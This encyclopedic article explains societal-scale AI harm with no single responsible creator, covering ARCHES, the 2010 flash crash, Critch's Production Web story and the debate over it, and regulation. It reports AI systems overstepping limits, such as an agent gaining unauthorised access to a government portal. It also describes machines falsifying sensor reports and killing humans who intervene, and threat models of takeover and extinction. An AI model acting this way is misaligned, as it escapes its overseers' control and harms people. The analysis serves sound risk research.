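# Societal-Scale AI Harm When No One Creator Is Responsible

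## The idea of AI harm with no responsible creator, up to 2020

Diffusion of responsibility is a type of AI risk in which automated systems harm a whole society although no single person, company or government is mainly responsible for building or deploying them. Each system may work as its owner intended, and the harm comes from many systems interacting with one another and with people. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, AI researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, named this risk in *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of AI risks that lists it as Type 1. They call harm societal-scale when it affects a whole society, or when harm to individuals and groups is widespread enough to count as harm to society.

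Most research on catastrophic risk from AI had dealt with one AI system controlled by one person or group. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, supplied terms that also cover cases with more people or more systems. They treat any use of AI as people delegating a task to machines, and they label each case by the number of people, then the number of machines. In single/single delegation, one stakeholder (a person, or an institution united enough to act like one) relies on one AI system. In multi/multi delegation, many stakeholders rely on many systems. Single/single alignment means that one system does what its one user or owner wants. Critch and Krueger thought researchers had neglected the separate question of whether a world full of such systems would be safe.

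In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) approached the same gap from a policy perspective. They objected to sorting AI risks into misuse, where someone uses AI unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm and on one agent, such as a villain or a careless engineer, whose better behaviour would have made the harm much less likely. Structural risk comes from actors' circumstances and incentives, and it stays roughly the same even if one actor behaves differently. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

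Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent but still contested reading, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise fast and completely or not at all, which helped bring on a war that many of them entered defensively. Nobody misused the trains, and they ran as designed. Structural causes can also contribute to what looks like a plain accident. An Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. The crash was both an accident and a structural failure, and most real events will probably also mix categories.

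### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The standard real case of diffuse responsibility is the crash of 6 May 2010, when interactions among many firms' trading algorithms caused US stocks to fall sharply within minutes. *TASRA* puts the loss at over a trillion dollars. The staffs of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published their findings that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash* (2017), by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, reproduces the chronology.

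Traders were already nervous that afternoon, and there were few orders. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 stock index, to hedge shares it held. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The program kept its sales at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, so it was designed to sell faster whenever other people traded more, whatever their reason.

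High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within seconds, were among the buyers of the first contracts sold. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought the cheaper futures and sold the matching shares and index funds, which spread the selling to the stock market. In thirteen minutes the program sold about 35,000 contracts. By 2:45:28, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose. Many individual securities kept falling for several more minutes, and between 2:40 and 3:00 over 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 the E-mini had nearly returned to its earlier price.

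Critch and Russell's claim that humans were able to intervene afterwards and reverse the damage is only partly right. Exchanges did cancel some of the worst trades, but the fall in the futures market stopped when software paused trading. Regulators wanted more automatic safeguards. Within the month, SEC chairman Mary Schapiro testified that her agency was working with the exchanges on circuit breakers for individual stocks, which halt trading once a price has moved too far. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner when the staff report came out, Chilton (2010) also asked for circuit breakers, and for limits on how far a price may rise or fall.

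Chilton also took the report to show that "there was no one culprit". That goes somewhat too far, because the report does identify a trigger, the mutual fund's sell program. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* recounts that some 250 firms traded E-mini futures between two and three o'clock that afternoon. Early in their inquiry, the regulators drew attention to one that had executed only sell orders between 2:32 and 2:51. Analysts disagree about how hard this seller pushed the market. The market data vendor Nanex argued that the seller's program never submitted orders that execute immediately, but two later researchers, Menkveld and Yueshen, found that half of its orders were of that kind.

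Kirilenko and colleagues studied how the other programs behaved, using records of every E-mini trade, by account, from 3 to 6 May. They picked out the accounts that acted as middlemen on the first three days, buying and selling without building up large positions, and split them into high-frequency traders and slower market makers. They tested, second by second, whether the link between each group's holdings and the price changed during the crash. It changed for the market makers, but while prices were falling it did not change significantly for the high-frequency traders. The middlemen's combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, against a sell order of 75,000. As far as these tests can show, the fastest programs traded on 6 May as they had all week, and they had no room to absorb a sale of that size. The study does not independently confirm the official account, because the regulators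 drew part of that account from an early version of the study, and all four authors had worked for the CFTC.

Five years later prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader who worked from his parents' home. He originally faced 22 counts, and in November 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders. Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016) describes the charges as alleging that he contributed to the crash. According to the CFTC's proposed settlement, summarised in MLex's *Flash crash trader pleads guilty, agrees to $38 million fine* (2016), he manipulated the E-mini market on at least 12 days between April 2010 and March 2014. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention rather than prison, partly because he had helped catch other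 cheats. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) says only that his bogus trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

The crash was more than a simple case of misuse, even though Sarao was convicted. He spoofed the market on at least a dozen days over four years without causing a comparable collapse each time, so his spoofing cannot have been enough by itself. The fund's order was legal, though it seems to have been clumsy. Several parties share the blame and nobody clearly carries most of it, which is enough to meet Critch and Russell's definition.

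The crash fits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's idea of structural risk less well. Without the sell program, 6 May would probably have been an ordinary bad afternoon, so a change in one agent's behaviour might well have made a large difference that day. The idea fits the general chance of such days better. Kirilenko and colleagues point to similar events in the US Treasury markets on 15 October 2014, and suggest that such episodes may belong to a "new normal".

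### The argument of ARCHES

ARCHES, by Critch and Krueger, surveys 29 research directions that might make human extinction less likely. Critch and Krueger say outright that they are not predicting a catastrophe, but they argue in the opening chapters that one could happen with nobody in charge of it.

Critch and Krueger deliberately define an "AI system" loosely, as any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not the units or their makers cooperate. A whole economy of machines can therefore count as one system. Such a system is prepotent if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and if no group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse the change. They list three abilities that might be enough: doing science and engineering better than all human experts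 together, copying itself faster than people can respond, or talking nations into giving up their resources. None of these requires a machine that surpasses people at everything, just as a virus can kill a host far more intelligent than itself.

The second half of that definition requires that humans be unable to stop the change even if they all suddenly agreed that it should stop. A society that could switch its machines off but never agrees to do so does not meet it. Critch and Krueger also set aside a neighbouring case, which they call "extinctive" AI, where people cannot stop the change a prepotent system brings but could still prevent their own extinction at every point, and never do. It seems that diffuse responsibility could naturally lead to this outcome.

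Critch and Krueger next make what they call the human fragility argument. People need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food, and a narrow range of temperature, pressure and radiation, while machines can already work under the sea, in space and on Mars. Most possible future states of the Earth would kill us, so a prepotent system that nobody had taken care to make safe would probably bring about one of those states, much as a planet picked at random would probably be uninhabitable. An obvious objection is that AI systems are not picked at random, because engineers build them for human customers. Critch and Krueger accept that the danger depends on how much coordinated effort goes into safety, but they decline to say how much would suffice. The argument is therefore strongest where that effort is missing.

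Critch and Krueger argue that there may well be no single responsible creator, because single/single delegation, in which one stakeholder delegates to one AI system, will not last. Once such delegation works with a powerful system, outsiders will want a share of the control, and the system's creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and rival groups have strong reasons to reproduce what they have seen. They call this the multiplicity thesis, and it has an awkward consequence for safety research. A breakthrough in making single systems serve single owners helps researchers with the harder problem of many owners and many systems (multi/multi delegation). But it also makes the systems worth selling, and releasing them to many customers creates a multi/multi situation that nobody designed for.

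Critch and Krueger sort the ways an unsurvivable system might come into use, first by asking whether any single team was primarily responsible for developing it. If none was, the case is Type 1a, uncoordinated development, the forerunner of Type 1 in TASRA. In their example, Group A deploys a powerful system for managing machine learning development online. The system is not prepotent because it lacks some key cognitive ability. Around the same time, Group B releases an open-source algorithm. Group A's system finds the algorithm, uses it to gain the missing ability, and becomes prepotent. Nobody has made the combination safe, since neither group set out to build it. Members of both groups might even have seen the danger and carried on, as countries do with carbon emissions.

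One could fairly put most of the blame here on Group A, which released a system able to extend itself with whatever it found online. Critch and Krueger claim only that "one could argue" that neither group was solely responsible. They propose assessing what publicly available algorithms and hardware could do in combination, to keep "AI pollution" from slowly building up in the world.

The economic displacement scenario, Type 2b, is a clearer case. It belongs to a second tier of social conditions that make the first-tier disasters more likely. In this scenario, autonomous corporations outcompete and replace all human institutions. Idealists might set up the first ones to make finance, supply chains or manufacturing more transparent or efficient. Others move into mining, oil drilling and forestry and supply the rest with raw materials. Eventually a group of these companies can sustain and expand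 an economy with no humans in it. People then have nothing the companies need, so they can no longer use trade to influence them. The machine economy could now be prepotent. By the fragility argument, its waste and resource use would endanger people by default, unless the leading companies agreed to provide something like welfare and environmental protection for reasons other than profit. This is a Type 1a event because no single decision-maker deployed the economy.

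The weak step is from lost leverage to prepotence. People can control a company through trade, but also through laws, courts, ownership and, in the end, force. Under Critch and Krueger's definition, all of these would have to fail even if humanity were unanimous. Their scenario does not explain how this would happen and instead assumes that human institutions are already gone.

Because of this scenario, people often credit ARCHES with the Production Web, Critch's story of automated companies that trade among themselves until they no longer need humans. The 2020 paper's chapter on risk scenarios describes this kind of machine economy but doesn't use the name "Production Web".

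### Whether people would coordinate in time

Critch and Krueger leave open whether people would foresee and prevent such harm. On the optimistic view, institutions will manage powerful single/single systems by ordinary, non-technical means. For example, governments signed the Montreal Protocol against ozone-destroying chemicals in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage, and a community with no formal hierarchy agreed on the internet's protocols. On the pessimistic view, technology advances faster than its users can adapt. Critch and Krueger's examples are the flash crash and the First World War, in which commanders used outdated tactics against machine guns and mustard gas. They also ask the reader to imagine that in ten years half of humanity will think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might advance rapidly, but pollution and attempts to seize power might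 also increase.

These are analogies, and they suggest different conclusions largely because the events moved at different speeds. Fourteen years was quick for a treaty, but the E-mini market ran out of buyers in thirteen minutes. Critch and Krueger make no forecast, but they offer the value judgement that it is wise to work out the technical problems of multi/multi delegation before instability makes the solutions necessary. The flash crash supports this advice more than it supports pessimism, because the exchange had installed its five-second stop in advance, and the stop worked without the traders whose programs it interrupted having to agree on anything that afternoon.

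## The Production Web story and the dispute over it, 2021

The machine economy in ARCHES starts with human institutions already gone. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which Critch posted on the forum LessWrong on 31 March 2021, describes how they might disappear. Its stories are about multipolar failure, a catastrophe that several powerful actors or systems bring about together, with no single one as its cause. The main story, the Production Web, set off a long argument in the comments about whether such a catastrophe could happen if each AI system really served its owner.

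In the first version, AI researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning. Competing software companies build it into a "management assistant", which studies a firm's cash flow, workflows and staff relations and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work, even settling quarrels. Firms that don't adopt it become less competitive, so the software spreads through almost every industry, and in some firms it replaces the chief executive.

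Automated firms also make deals faster. Those in materials, property, construction and utilities trade more and more with one another, and with a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything. Eventually this group needs nothing from outside companies and becomes the Production Web. One member develops automated software engineers that can improve the management assistant. Within a few years, most of these companies replace their workers with software and robots, and the workers leave with generous payouts.

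People lose control of the companies in several ways. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Antitrust law focuses on consumer welfare, so it is hard to show harm in court when goods are plentiful and very cheap. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving humanity or only placating it. Eventually everyone agrees that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, but by then people depend on the factories for basic needs, and the factories are well defended. The companies then use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines do not need.

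The Production Web story explains much more than ARCHES did about how people might lose control, but it still has gaps. Consumer welfare is a test in antitrust cases, and a company that drained a country's drinking water would presumably break many other laws. The story also assumes that companies could defend their factories against a state.

### Why it does not matter who automates first

Critch then retells the story twice with the parts rearranged, and all three versions end in extinction. In version 1b, the first product is a coding assistant that replaces engineers and sometimes chief technology officers, and software for managers comes later. In version 1c, the banks keep up by automating themselves. Regulators demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and why, but some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries follow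 or lose influence. Some people ask their governments to shut the web down, but that would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

Critch calls what they have in common a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, meaning a process that tends to reach the same outcome no matter which agents (people, companies or AI systems) carry out its steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people may lead or follow. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere.

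A process like this usually has a control loop, feedback that pushes it back on course as a thermostat does with room temperature. In the Production Web, the loop is competitive pressure. Faster producers take business from slower ones, so a firm that keeps its human managers shrinks and a more automated rival takes its place. The outcome is the same whether managers or engineers are replaced first, and whether banks adapt or disappear. Critch acknowledges that this is close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural risk, but he thinks they paid too little attention to the loops that keep such processes going.

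Fixing or closing one company may therefore achieve little. Critch thinks two kinds of remedy are valuable and arguably necessary. One is to give every agent a strong aversion to human extinction and loss of control. The other is to lower competitive pressure to a tolerable level and find more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other, though he admits that somebody still has to work out what level is tolerable. He does not think all RAAPs are bad, since a market in which private regulators competed to control AI risks might be protective.

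The three versions illustrate robustness but can't establish it, because Critch wrote all of them to end the same way. Whether the real economy would behave like this depends on how strong the control loop is. A forum member who later reviewed the post had doubts about this, arguing that nearly all the scenarios assume a large part of the economy always can and does adopt the most efficient option. In the reviewer's view, big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against automation. The reviewer still ranked the post among the most important on AI risk, and expected that more work on the scenarios could account for most of these factors.

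Critch's argument requires only enough efficient firms to form a self-sufficient group. But that group has to include utilities, construction and property, where permits, regulated prices and local monopolies protect slow firms. The objection seems stronger for these industries than for software, and it suggests that the process would at least take longer than the story's "few years."

In one of Critch's faster versions of the story, a company releases free software for automated bargaining to promote its digital currency. Developers use it to set up organisations that run themselves, and within 60 days there are dozens. By the end of the first year their robots are building 100,000 free houses a day, and homeowners receive cars and yachts so that they won't press for regulation. In the second year the organisations cover the Earth with factories that build more factories.

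His other fast story is the flash war, in which two countries set automated systems to answer any attack with total retaliation, and a malfunction in one system starts a war that kills everyone. Human operators ordered to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack would produce the same result, because the underlying process would still be using major threats to deter major threats.

### Whether aligned firms would take part

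Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, objected that the systems in these stories already fail their own owners. If so, the stories show an ordinary failure of single/single alignment and do not justify a different kind of research. She did see two ways that having many systems could create extra technical problems. Systems that serve different users might reach an outcome that is worse for all of them, as when fishing fleets empty a shared sea. And safe systems might have to compete with unsafe ones already in use, so they would need to be safe without losing much performance.

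Critch said the shared-sea problem was exactly what he meant. He wanted more work in existing fields such as multi-agent learning, fairness and transparency, and denied calling for a new kind of research. He asked Kosoy to name one decision in the stories that showed a system badly misaligned with its user. He thought a catastrophe at the end did not prove that any such decision had occurred.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, made the same objection in more detail. He asked at what point an aligned firm would start using its resources against its shareholders' interests. He argued that such a firm would automate, trade and produce as efficiently as any other. Competition explains why it would produce and invest so much, but the firm could still give the proceeds to its owners. If the firm was heading for disaster, its automated chief executive could explain this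 to the board. If oxygen ran short, aligned machines would work as hard to secure it as they now work to secure electricity.

Critch answered that the board itself gives up control. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that its decisions match what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, and rivals have dropped theirs, so the board tells the system to stop checking in. The system may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but neither the boards nor their systems manage to agree to stop. Critch suggested that this is partly because of antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

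He added that alignment is a matter of degree, and that treating a number very close to 1 as 1 is dangerous because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost zero. The arithmetic is right (about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴), but it applies only if small faults compound and nobody corrects them. That is roughly what happens once the check-ins stop, so this reply depends on the previous one.

Christiano accepted that alignment is a matter of degree, but he thought the systems in the story were very poorly aligned because they knew how to do something much better for their owners and didn't do it. To him, a system that keeps its owner content from day to day while drifting away from what the owner really wants was a central example of misalignment. Another commenter suggested that the two men might be imagining check-ins that take different amounts of effort. If a small team could do one in a couple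 of days, a system that skips them is only slightly misaligned to begin with. If each one took a large share of the effort that went into training the system, Christiano's description fits better.

Christiano has the stronger argument about the story as written. In it, the companies' true objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters that training tuned for productive business, and Critch accepted the word "misaligned" for companies like that. The Production Web is therefore not a clear example of well-behaved systems causing a disaster together. The check-in story, which Critch told only in the comments, comes closer because each board gets the speed it asked for, and asks for it in response to what the other boards have done.

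Kosoy raised another objection, which also applies to the check-in story. She argued that if people solve single/single alignment, they can ask their aligned systems to work out how to cooperate. Even uncooperative systems would have a reason to redesign themselves as cooperative ones if they saw some chance that others would too. She therefore thought it plausible, though not certain, that solving alignment would nearly solve cooperation. Critch generally held that being aligned does not make a system good at bargaining, and Christiano agreed. But a system could presumably learn to bargain if its owner wanted it to, so Kosoy's argument depends largely on timing. The systems would have to find a workable agreement, and their owners would have to accept it, before the race had gone too far.

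### Whether governments would step in

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-term effects of AI, doubted that governments would let this happen. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan together had an annual output of over $40 trillion, and China over $14 trillion. He argued that these powers regulate companies and invade small countries over threats much less serious than their own extinction, and that they have avoided nuclear war with each other. If each AI system were reasonably well aligned with the person or group it served (single/single alignment), AI advisers would warn leaders that they were about to die along with everyone else. A handful of governments could then force a slowdown, and they are few enough to reach a deal.

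Shulman conceded that this would change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the great powers before those powers could prevent it. He also thought it possible but unlikely that the United States and China would knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers. Overall, he expected most of the risk to be removed by methods good enough to produce systems that try to help and don't lie to their users or kill them.

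Critch replied that he saw at least a 10% chance of a race this century in which two or more cultures gradually give up control of their technology until humanity goes extinct without wanting to. He put the chance of a single power or system taking over the world at about 3% at most. Both estimates had fallen a good deal over the previous three years, because computer scientists had begun to discuss such harms openly and governments were pressing to regulate the industry. The estimates are personal judgements not based on a model, but they show that he did not see a single runaway system as the main danger.

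He also described how the warning Shulman relied on might never come. Suppose two cultures both want to preserve human values, but a group emerges in one of them that cares more about efficient business. The change is too gradual to make the two cultures' leaders negotiate. The group makes its own culture more productive, and the other culture feels threatened and encourages a similar group at home. The people in charge have changed, while the technology has done what these groups want throughout.

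Another commenter proposed a version of the flash war in which the systems are aligned but incompetent. Leaders hand military decisions to systems that have done well in other fields, and these sincerely recommend hair-trigger threats. Shulman found it hard to believe that anyone would delegate so completely and irreversibly to systems that bad at the job. He argued that an AI capable enough to be trusted with nuclear weapons should also be able to forecast that its strategy might end in war. The commenter was less sure that leaders would judge their systems correctly, especially under pressure from rivals.

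### How much caution costs

The argument between Critch and Christiano eventually became one about speed. Critch feared that organisations interested only in acquiring more resources would outcompete those that also cared about something else, such as people having good relationships with their children. Christiano thought they would win very slowly. He gave the example of a careful actor that saves 95% of its income and spends another 4% on human welfare, while everyone else saves 99%. By the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, he said, the careful actor's share of it would have fallen by about half.

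If the economy grows by a factor of G and the careful actor grows at a fraction r of the general rate, the actor's wealth grows by a factor of G^r and its share of the economy is multiplied by G^(r−1). In Christiano's example, the economy grows 10,000-fold and r is 95/99, or about 0.96, assuming growth is proportional to saving. The actor then keeps roughly 69% of its original share, since 10,000^(−0.04) is about 0.69. Christiano's rough figure of a half was therefore too pessimistic, and his point is slightly stronger than he made it. At 3% a year, which is close to today's growth rate, a 10,000-fold increase would take about 310 years.

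A company loses much more of its share if caution slows its growth by more than a few per cent. As an illustration that neither man offered, suppose human oversight halved a company's growth rate, so that r is 0.5. After the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the company would have 10,000^(−0.5), or 1%, of its original share. It would have lost half its share by the time the economy had quadrupled. A company that grew 10% more slowly than the rest would keep about 40% of its share over the same 10,000-fold increase.

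The dispute depends on how much caution would handicap a company, and Critch and Christiano had different handicaps in mind. Critch agreed that supporting humans would take few resources in the long run, but he worried about the early years, when rivals drop their safeguards to move faster. Christiano thought the only large handicap was likely to come from aligning individual systems, because a misaligned company might be easier to build than one whose shareholders keep real control. If so, better alignment research would directly reduce the handicap. Neither had measurements of how much human oversight slows a company down.

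A company can also grow richer while its share of the economy shrinks. If it keeps 1% of its original share of an economy 10,000 times larger, it is 100 times richer than when it started. For the story to end in extinction, the faster companies must take or ruin things that the slower ones can't buy back, such as the atmosphere. Christiano thought competition was most likely to do harm through war and insecure property rights, and that the treaties people would want in order to prevent these deserved more attention.

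Christiano also questioned whether the fast companies would work together against everyone else, as Critch's account seemed to require. Critch had borrowed the idea that groups with a single shared goal coordinate better than groups with mixed goals. On this view, the parts of two cultures devoted to production might join forces and overwhelm both cultures. Christiano asked why an American widget maker would share its methods with a Chinese one, when firms that gave away their secrets would lose money and shrink. Critch answered that two monopolies might well agree to charge each other less if both gained. His answer is plausible, but it explains ordinary trade better than it explains an alliance against humanity.

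### What the two sides agreed on

A week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), which he described as similar in many ways. In the story, AI systems run factories, finance and defence, and people soon understand too little to judge the systems' decisions, so they judge the results. When a system commits fraud, people add audits and cameras and train the systems to avoid anything that would later look bad. No country dares to stop alone because it fears becoming militarily irrelevant. Eventually only machines understand how everything works, and they have learned to make sure that nobody reports a problem. The reports stay perfect while the machines corrupt or destroy the sensors and stop or kill humans who try to intervene.

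Christiano deliberately assumed a society that handles AI more competently than he expected and an alignment problem somewhat harder than he expected. Competition also matters in his story, but the disaster comes from the goals the AI systems have learned. His title calls the story an alignment failure, while Critch's title calls the Production Web a multipolar failure.

Rohin Shah, who covered both stories in his *Alignment Newsletter*, thought they described much the same events. In his view, each was plausible because people failed to coordinate and the systems were misaligned, and neither would be very plausible if either failure were much milder. Critch agreed. On this view, the Production Web gives no reason to expect a catastrophe from aligned systems alone, and improving either coordination or alignment could prevent one.

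Christiano and Critch agreed on more than the length of their argument suggests. Christiano agreed that the world would be safer if people reached mutually beneficial deals more often, and that AI might make such deals easier or harder. Critch agreed that better alignment methods would help for any given deployment date, and he said the problem was a failure "to cooperate on alignment". He expected companies to make their systems reliable enough to serve the companies' own interests, but not reliable enough for an economy that keeps humans alive. Christiano also doubted that commercial incentives would produce enough safety, because customers would be fairly happy with systems that merely appeared to do a good job.

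They still disagreed about what a new researcher should work on. Critch recommended studying cooperation between many people and many systems, because he thought companies would pay for alignment work anyway. Christiano replied that few people were working on alignment yet, and that a field is hard to expand quickly once it becomes urgent. Shah guessed that alignment was the better choice for technical researchers, but he thought a person's interest in either subject mattered more, and Critch agreed emphatically.

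## TASRA's first risk type and what law has done about it since 2023

Critch and Russell built *TASRA* like a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to find every way a machine can fail. The engineer writes the failure at the root and divides its possible causes with a series of tests. If the answers to each test cover every case, every possible cause ends up on some branch. The root of *TASRA*'s tree is harm to society from AI, and its tests concern accountability: whose actions led to the risk, whether those actors were unified, and whether they acted deliberately.

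TASRA classifies a harm as Type 1 if no single institution was primarily responsible for it. The other five types are an impact bigger than the creators expected, an impact worse than they expected, wilful indifference to side effects, weaponisation by criminals, and weaponisation by states.

When Critch announced *TASRA*, he hoped it would show people outside LessWrong that exhaustive arguments are a good way to identify risks. *TASRA* concedes that completeness alone is easy to achieve, because sorting harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would also leave nothing out. Whether the tree sorts cases usefully matters more.

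### Three cases on the tree

In *Self-Fulfilling Pessimism* (Story 1a), scientists develop an algorithm that answers questions about people using public and purchasable data, and anyone can use it for free. Employers ask it whether an applicant is likely to be arrested within a year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders struggle to find work, and some steal to meet basic needs. Police use the same algorithm to choose whom to investigate, and because unemployment predicts property crime, they arrest more unemployed people. The algorithm picks up news of the arrests from social media and rates the same people as even riskier, so employers turn more of them away.

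How far this loop would go depends on its strength, which Critch and Russell do not discuss. Suppose the algorithm always overstates a group's arrest rate by 2 percentage points, and each extra point of predicted risk causes g extra points of real arrests. If g is below 1, the prediction settles 2/(1 − g) points above the group's original rate, which is 4 points when g is 0.5 and 20 points when g is 0.9. In the second case, 18 of the 20 points are a real increase in arrests, so an employer who checked the predictions would find them nearly right. If g is 1 or more, the rate keeps rising until something outside the loop stops it.

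The employers and the police both get roughly the service they wanted, so this story is a better example than the Production Web of how systems can serve their users and still do harm together. It is a less clear example of Type 1, because one group of scientists created the algorithm, and Critch and Russell introduce Type 1 as the case where no single institution was primarily responsible for creating the technology. A few lines later they write "creation or deployment", which fits the story better, since thousands of employers and police forces deploy the tool. Under Type 2, they also acknowledge that their Type 1 stories show how copying or modifying a technology can take it far beyond what its creators intended.

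TASRA's second story is a revised Production Web. In 2021 Critch loosely described each company's goal as "maximizing production", and Christiano objected that no firm aligned with its shareholders would have that goal. In the 2023 version, the companies want a vague mixture of profit, size, market share and social status, which their software learned by imitating human business leaders. The ending is also less certain. At best, people shut the companies down and face decades of economic dislocation and perhaps famine. At worst, they fight the companies or die before they can organise a defence.

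The new goals are more believable because nobody has to choose them, but they don't resolve Christiano's objection. The software has learned how leaders behave in ordinary business, where the oxygen supply is never at stake, but it hasn't learned everything they want. The revised story therefore still depends on a failure of single/single alignment, though a more plausible one.

A real incident from June 2026 belongs on a different branch. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that OpenAI's research team had an agent look into public spending on medicine. The agent tried various techniques to get the information and gained unauthorised access to a government statistics portal, including files that were not public. By late September, investigators had found no evidence that it had accessed personal information. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026),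 OpenAI says the incident happened during internal training and evaluation, and apologises for it.

OpenAI both built the agent and ran it, so this was not Type 1. It most resembles a small case of Type 2, where a system's effects reach further than its creators expected. Strictly, the harm was too small to fit anywhere in TASRA's tree, which covers only harm to a whole society.

### How well the category holds up

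Critch and Russell call Type 1 a hedge in case Types 2 to 6 miss something. This is sensible, but it makes Type 1 partly a category for leftovers. It could include both a war jointly started by two governments' AI systems and a slow rise in discrimination, which would need quite different remedies.

"Primarily responsible" is also a matter of degree, and the paper sets no threshold. Suppose 500 companies deploy agents that jointly cause a shortage of some essential good, and 400 of the agents run on one developer's model. No company that deployed an agent bears much of the blame. The developer might, depending on what it could have foreseen, and two careful analysts might well classify the case differently. The category therefore seems more useful as a reminder to look for harms that company-by-company checks would miss than as a way to decide who is accountable.

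Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) met a related difficulty at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) when they tried to unify dozens of existing classifications for *The AI Risk Repository*. They found that high-level categories such as "Diffusion of responsibility" concern how or why a harm happens, while narrower ones such as "Noisy Training Data" name a particular hazard. The two kinds did not correspond, so the team built one classification by cause and another by subject.

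Even the causal classification does not record how many parties were involved, which is what distinguishes Type 1. It records whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether the outcome was intended, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. The classification by subject does include "multi-agent risks", which Slattery and colleagues found in only 5% of the documents they reviewed, but that figure measures how much researchers had written about the subject, not how likely the harm is.

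### Regulating algorithms like food and drugs

Critch and Russell draw three problems from their Type 1 stories. The first is regulatory. They think governments will eventually need to regulate algorithms and their interactions with people, as governments now regulate food and drugs. Their example is lead in food, which can slowly damage the mental health of a whole population even when no single meal contains enough for anyone to notice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore relies on testing and classification, and on strict record-keeping by shops and pharmacies.

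The comparison works best for harms that add up. If a regulator limits the lead in each product, it can be fairly confident about the total amount of lead. But a trading program can pass every test on its own and still behave badly in a market full of other programs.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes furthest towards the food-and-drug model. It requires companies that sell AI for high-risk uses, such as hiring, to assess their systems before sale and monitor them afterwards. Another company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or sells it under its own name, takes on these duties, and most suppliers of components must agree in writing what information and help they will give the provider. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties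 since August 2025, and those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce risks to society at large.

The Act would probably stop much of Story 1a without anyone having to decide who was to blame. It bans using AI to predict, from profiling alone, whether a person will commit a crime, and it treats hiring software as high-risk. But legislators had to foresee those uses. When nobody has foreseen a harm, each company can meet its own duties while no one examines how the companies' systems interact.

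The United States has no general regulator for algorithms. A bill that senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would move towards the FDA's approach by requiring developers of advanced systems to take part in a federal evaluation programme before release. Like the FDA's drug reviews, the programme would evaluate one developer's product at a time, so it would suit Types 2 and 3 better than Type 1.

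### What computing thresholds can catch

Critch and Russell suggest that heavy use of computing could also trigger oversight. They cite a proposal that Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, made to the US Senate in April 2023. Under his proposal, companies would report training runs above 10²⁷ bit operations, clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, and models with more than 100 billion parameters. President Biden adopted a version of this in an executive order that October, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI passed in 2025, also uses the 10²⁶ threshold.

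Many leading models now fall below that threshold. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) gives data on the training of Anthropic's models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user backslashN adds that the count includes the later stages of training, and worries that international agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters may already be out of date.

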